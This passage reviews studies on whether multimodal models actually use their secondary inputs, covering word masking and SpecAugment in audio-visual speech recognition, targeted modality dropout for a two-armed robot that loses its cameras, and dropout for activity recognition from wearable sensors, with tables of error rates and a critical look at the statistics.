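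To test whether the video served only as regularization, the researchers gave the model frames from unrelated videos. On clean audio, these frames raised the error rate of the model trained with random masking from 9.11% to 9.53%, so its output depends on the frames. The audio-only model's error rate was 9.19%. Losing the benefit of the correct video therefore accounts for only 0.08 points of the 0.42-point increase, and the other 0.34 points are harm from misleading frames. They say wrong frames also raised the error rate in the other conditions, but give no figures for noisy audio, where the video helped most.

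### Recordings with natural noise

Gabeur and colleagues also collected VisSpeech, a set of 508 clips with a variety of accents and natural background noise, including chatter, music and laughter. They searched instructional videos for clips on which an automatic speech recognizer made many errors, and kept those whose words best matched the picture.

| Training | Audio-only | With video | Relative benefit |
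|---|---|---|---|
| How2 only, no masking | 44.57% | 43.41% | 2.6% |
| Both collections, no masking | 12.69% | 11.91% | 6.1% |
| Both, random masking | 12.35% | 11.86% | 3.9% |
| Both, content-word masking | 12.72% | 11.28% | 11.3% |

Here random masking reduced the benefit of video, while content-word masking nearly doubled it. The differences are small in absolute terms. The clips average 12.2 words each and total about 6,200, so video corrected a net 48 words without masking, 30 with random masking and 89 with content-word masking. Gabeur and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and a difference of 18 words could easily be chance. The advantage of content-word masking is more convincing but still comes from one run.

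The other evidence is a comparison between types of words. With content-word masking, video lowered the error rate by 1.18 points on content words and by 0.33 points on the most common words. We would expect this difference if the model used the picture, since a picture can't supply a word like "the". However, a picture can't supply many content words either, such as "definitely". Content words are also probably harder to recognize, which leaves more errors for any improvement to correct.

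The published examples suggest that models use the picture differently here than in the masked-speech studies. The audio-only model wrote "door" for "dough" and "con" for "coin", and the model with video got both right. The sound had already narrowed the choice to a few similar words, so the model only needed the picture to pick among them. When a word is silenced, many more words are possible. A model could therefore be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, and recovery rates for silenced words may not predict performance in real noise well.

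### Silence when nobody is speaking

Three of the AVATAR researchers, Seo, Nagrani and Schmid, then entered the model in a competition to transcribe first-person videos from the Ego4D collection. In *AVATAR submission to the Ego4D AV Transcription Challenge* (2022), they tested models trained with and without masking on two versions of the validation videos. One version was cut at sentence boundaries, and the other was cut into 20-second segments because the competition's test videos came without sentence boundaries. The table gives word error rates for the model with video.

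| Masking in training | Clips cut by sentence | Fixed 20-second segments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.30% | 64.02% |
| Random words | 55.43% | 65.94% |
| Content words | 55.27% | 66.26% |

Training with masking improved results by about 1 point on the sentence clips but worsened them by about 2 points on the fixed segments, which contain long silences. Seo and colleagues suggest that masked training taught the model to guess words from the picture whenever the audio was silent, so it added words when nobody was speaking. They won the competition with the model trained without masking.

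This problem comes directly from using silence as a mask. In masked training, a silence in place of a word always means the transcript contains something the model can't hear, whereas silence in everyday recordings usually means there is nothing to transcribe.

If their explanation is right, the errors would be evidence that the model uses the picture, though not helpfully. But they don't report how many words the model added or whether those words named things in view. They also don't report an audio-only model with masked training on the same segments. Such a model might add just as many words from the language prior, so comparing the two would show whether the extra words came from the picture.

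### Masking without word boundaries

Instead of masking words, Oneață and Cucu blanked out random parts of the audio using SpecAugment, a standard method of speech augmentation. A blank can start in the middle of a word or remove only its high frequencies, so it doesn't correspond to a single missing word. The method also needs no software to find where words begin and end. Oneață and Cucu expected training on damaged audio to make the model rely more on the image, even when the test speech was intact.

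The table gives word error rates without and with augmentation. Of the two models with images, one attaches a single image vector to every slice of audio, and the other adds a list of image vectors to the end of the audio sequence.

| Model | Spoken captions | Instructional videos | Spoken descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-only | 3.8 → 4.2% | 11.8 → 11.2% | 4.3 → 4.5% |
| Image attached to each slice | 4.8 → 4.3% | 11.8 → 11.1% | 4.1 → 3.9% |
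| Image added to the sequence | 4.0 → 4.7% | 11.8 → 10.8% | 4.2 → 4.0% |

Augmentation improved the models with images in five of six cases and the audio-only model in one of three. The spoken descriptions are the most interesting case because many of the recordings are noisy or accented. On these, augmentation increased the advantage of the models with images from 0.1–0.2 points to 0.5–0.6, partly because the audio-only model got worse. Compared with the best audio-only model, the advantage is 0.3–0.4 points.

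One would expect this pattern if augmentation made the models use the image more, but Oneață and Cucu did not test this by swapping or removing the images. Some corrections look visual, such as "egg" in place of "eight", but others, such as removing a repeated "on your", do not. Scores improved somewhat, but there is no direct evidence about where the improvement came from.

Tian and colleagues did make this check in 2026, with a recognizer they had trained on examples of reasoning about both sound and video. They kept the audio the same and replaced the video with a random one or with black frames. Either change made the recognizer about as inaccurate as Doubao ASR, an existing speech recognizer. This is good evidence that its advantage came from the video, and the test didn't require masking any words. The random video also seems to have reduced accuracy little more than the black frames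 did, whereas wrong photographs made the 2020 speech model much less accurate than the audio-only model.

### A robot that loses its cameras

Outside speech, the main input may be the one that fails. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot from human demonstrations on six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug. The robot's control model receives images from three cameras, a written instruction and the motor currents, which indicate how hard the arms are pushing. Ordinary training made the model attend mostly to the images.

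Their method is a form of modality dropout that chooses which input to blank. At each training step, it computes the share of attention $p_m$ that each type of input receives, averaged over the layers of the network that produces the movements. At the next step, it blanks the input with the largest share in some of the examples. The fraction of examples rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends. The method also rewards the model for spreading its attention evenly:

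$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} - \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is highest when attention is split equally among the three inputs, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and with random input dropout without the entropy term. To simulate camera failures, they blanked all three cameras with a 10% chance each time the model planned its next short sequence of movements.

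| Training | Successes with cameras working | Successes with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The difference between 15 and 2 successes is too large to be due to chance, so targeted dropout made the robot more robust. Results for single tasks are much less certain because each is based on five attempts. The robot pulled out the plug more often with interruptions (5 of 5) than without (3 of 5), and with targeted dropout it never closed a zipper.

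It is less clear whether the robot used its motor currents when the cameras failed. About nine in ten planned sequences still had camera images, so the robot may have succeeded by avoiding disruptive movements until the images returned. When a sequence planned without images began, the commands jumped about 2.3 times as much as usual after training with targeted dropout and 3.1 times as much after ordinary training. The smaller increase with targeted dropout could mean that the model used the currents well or that it had learned a safe default movement. Blanking the motor currents during the interruptions would distinguish between these explanations.

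The attention shares can't settle the question either. At the end of training, the cameras had 37% of the attention, the motor currents 34% and the instruction 29%. There are general doubts about attention as a measure of reliance, and here the entropy term rewarded this balance directly and had produced it before any dropout began. Shikada and colleagues say they have not shown that balanced attention causes the robustness. They also note that the poor result of random dropout could come from the missing entropy term as well as from the random choice.

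### Missing wearable sensors

Liang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, tested ordinary modality dropout on recordings of people doing everyday tasks, such as packing a suitcase or making coffee. The model identifies which of eight activities a recording shows. It receives body positions from a motion-capture system, muscle signals from the forearm, eye movements, and readings from motion sensors worn on the hands. They trained one version of the model on complete inputs and another with a 30% chance of blanking each input, then removed inputs at test time. Scores are F1 averaged over the eight activities.

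| Inputs at test time | No dropout | Modality dropout | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.460 | 0.480 | +0.019 | 0.306 |
| No motion capture | 0.282 | 0.338 | +0.056 | 0.040 |
| No muscle signals | 0.469 | 0.466 | −0.003 | 0.776 |
| No eye movements | 0.452 | 0.453 | +0.001 | 0.975 |
| No hand sensors | 0.364 | 0.438 | +0.074 | 0.093 |
| Motion capture only | 0.347 | 0.394 | +0.047 | 0.189 |
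| Muscle signals only | 0.115 | 0.153 | +0.038 | 0.036 |
| Hand sensors only | 0.271 | 0.318 | +0.047 | 0.153 |

Each score is an average over 15 training runs, tested on people who were not in the training data. Modality dropout helped in seven of the eight conditions, but only two of the differences have a p-value below 0.05. With eight comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. The score of 0.153 with muscle signals alone is barely better than guessing among eight activities.

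The last three rows are better evidence than anything in the robot study on whether a model uses the remaining input. When only the hand sensors work, they are the model's only source of information about the current recording, and there are no surrounding words to guess from. A score of 0.318 is well above guessing, so the model must be using the hand sensors.

Modality dropout may teach the model to extract more from each sensor, or only to tolerate the zeros that replace missing inputs. Liang and colleagues also trained models on one type of sensor at a time, with some differences in setup. These scored 0.332 with hand sensors and 0.202 with muscle signals, slightly better than the dropout-trained model did with the same single input. This suggests that modality dropout made missing inputs less disruptive but did not help the model get more out of the remaining sensor than a model trained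 on that sensor alone.
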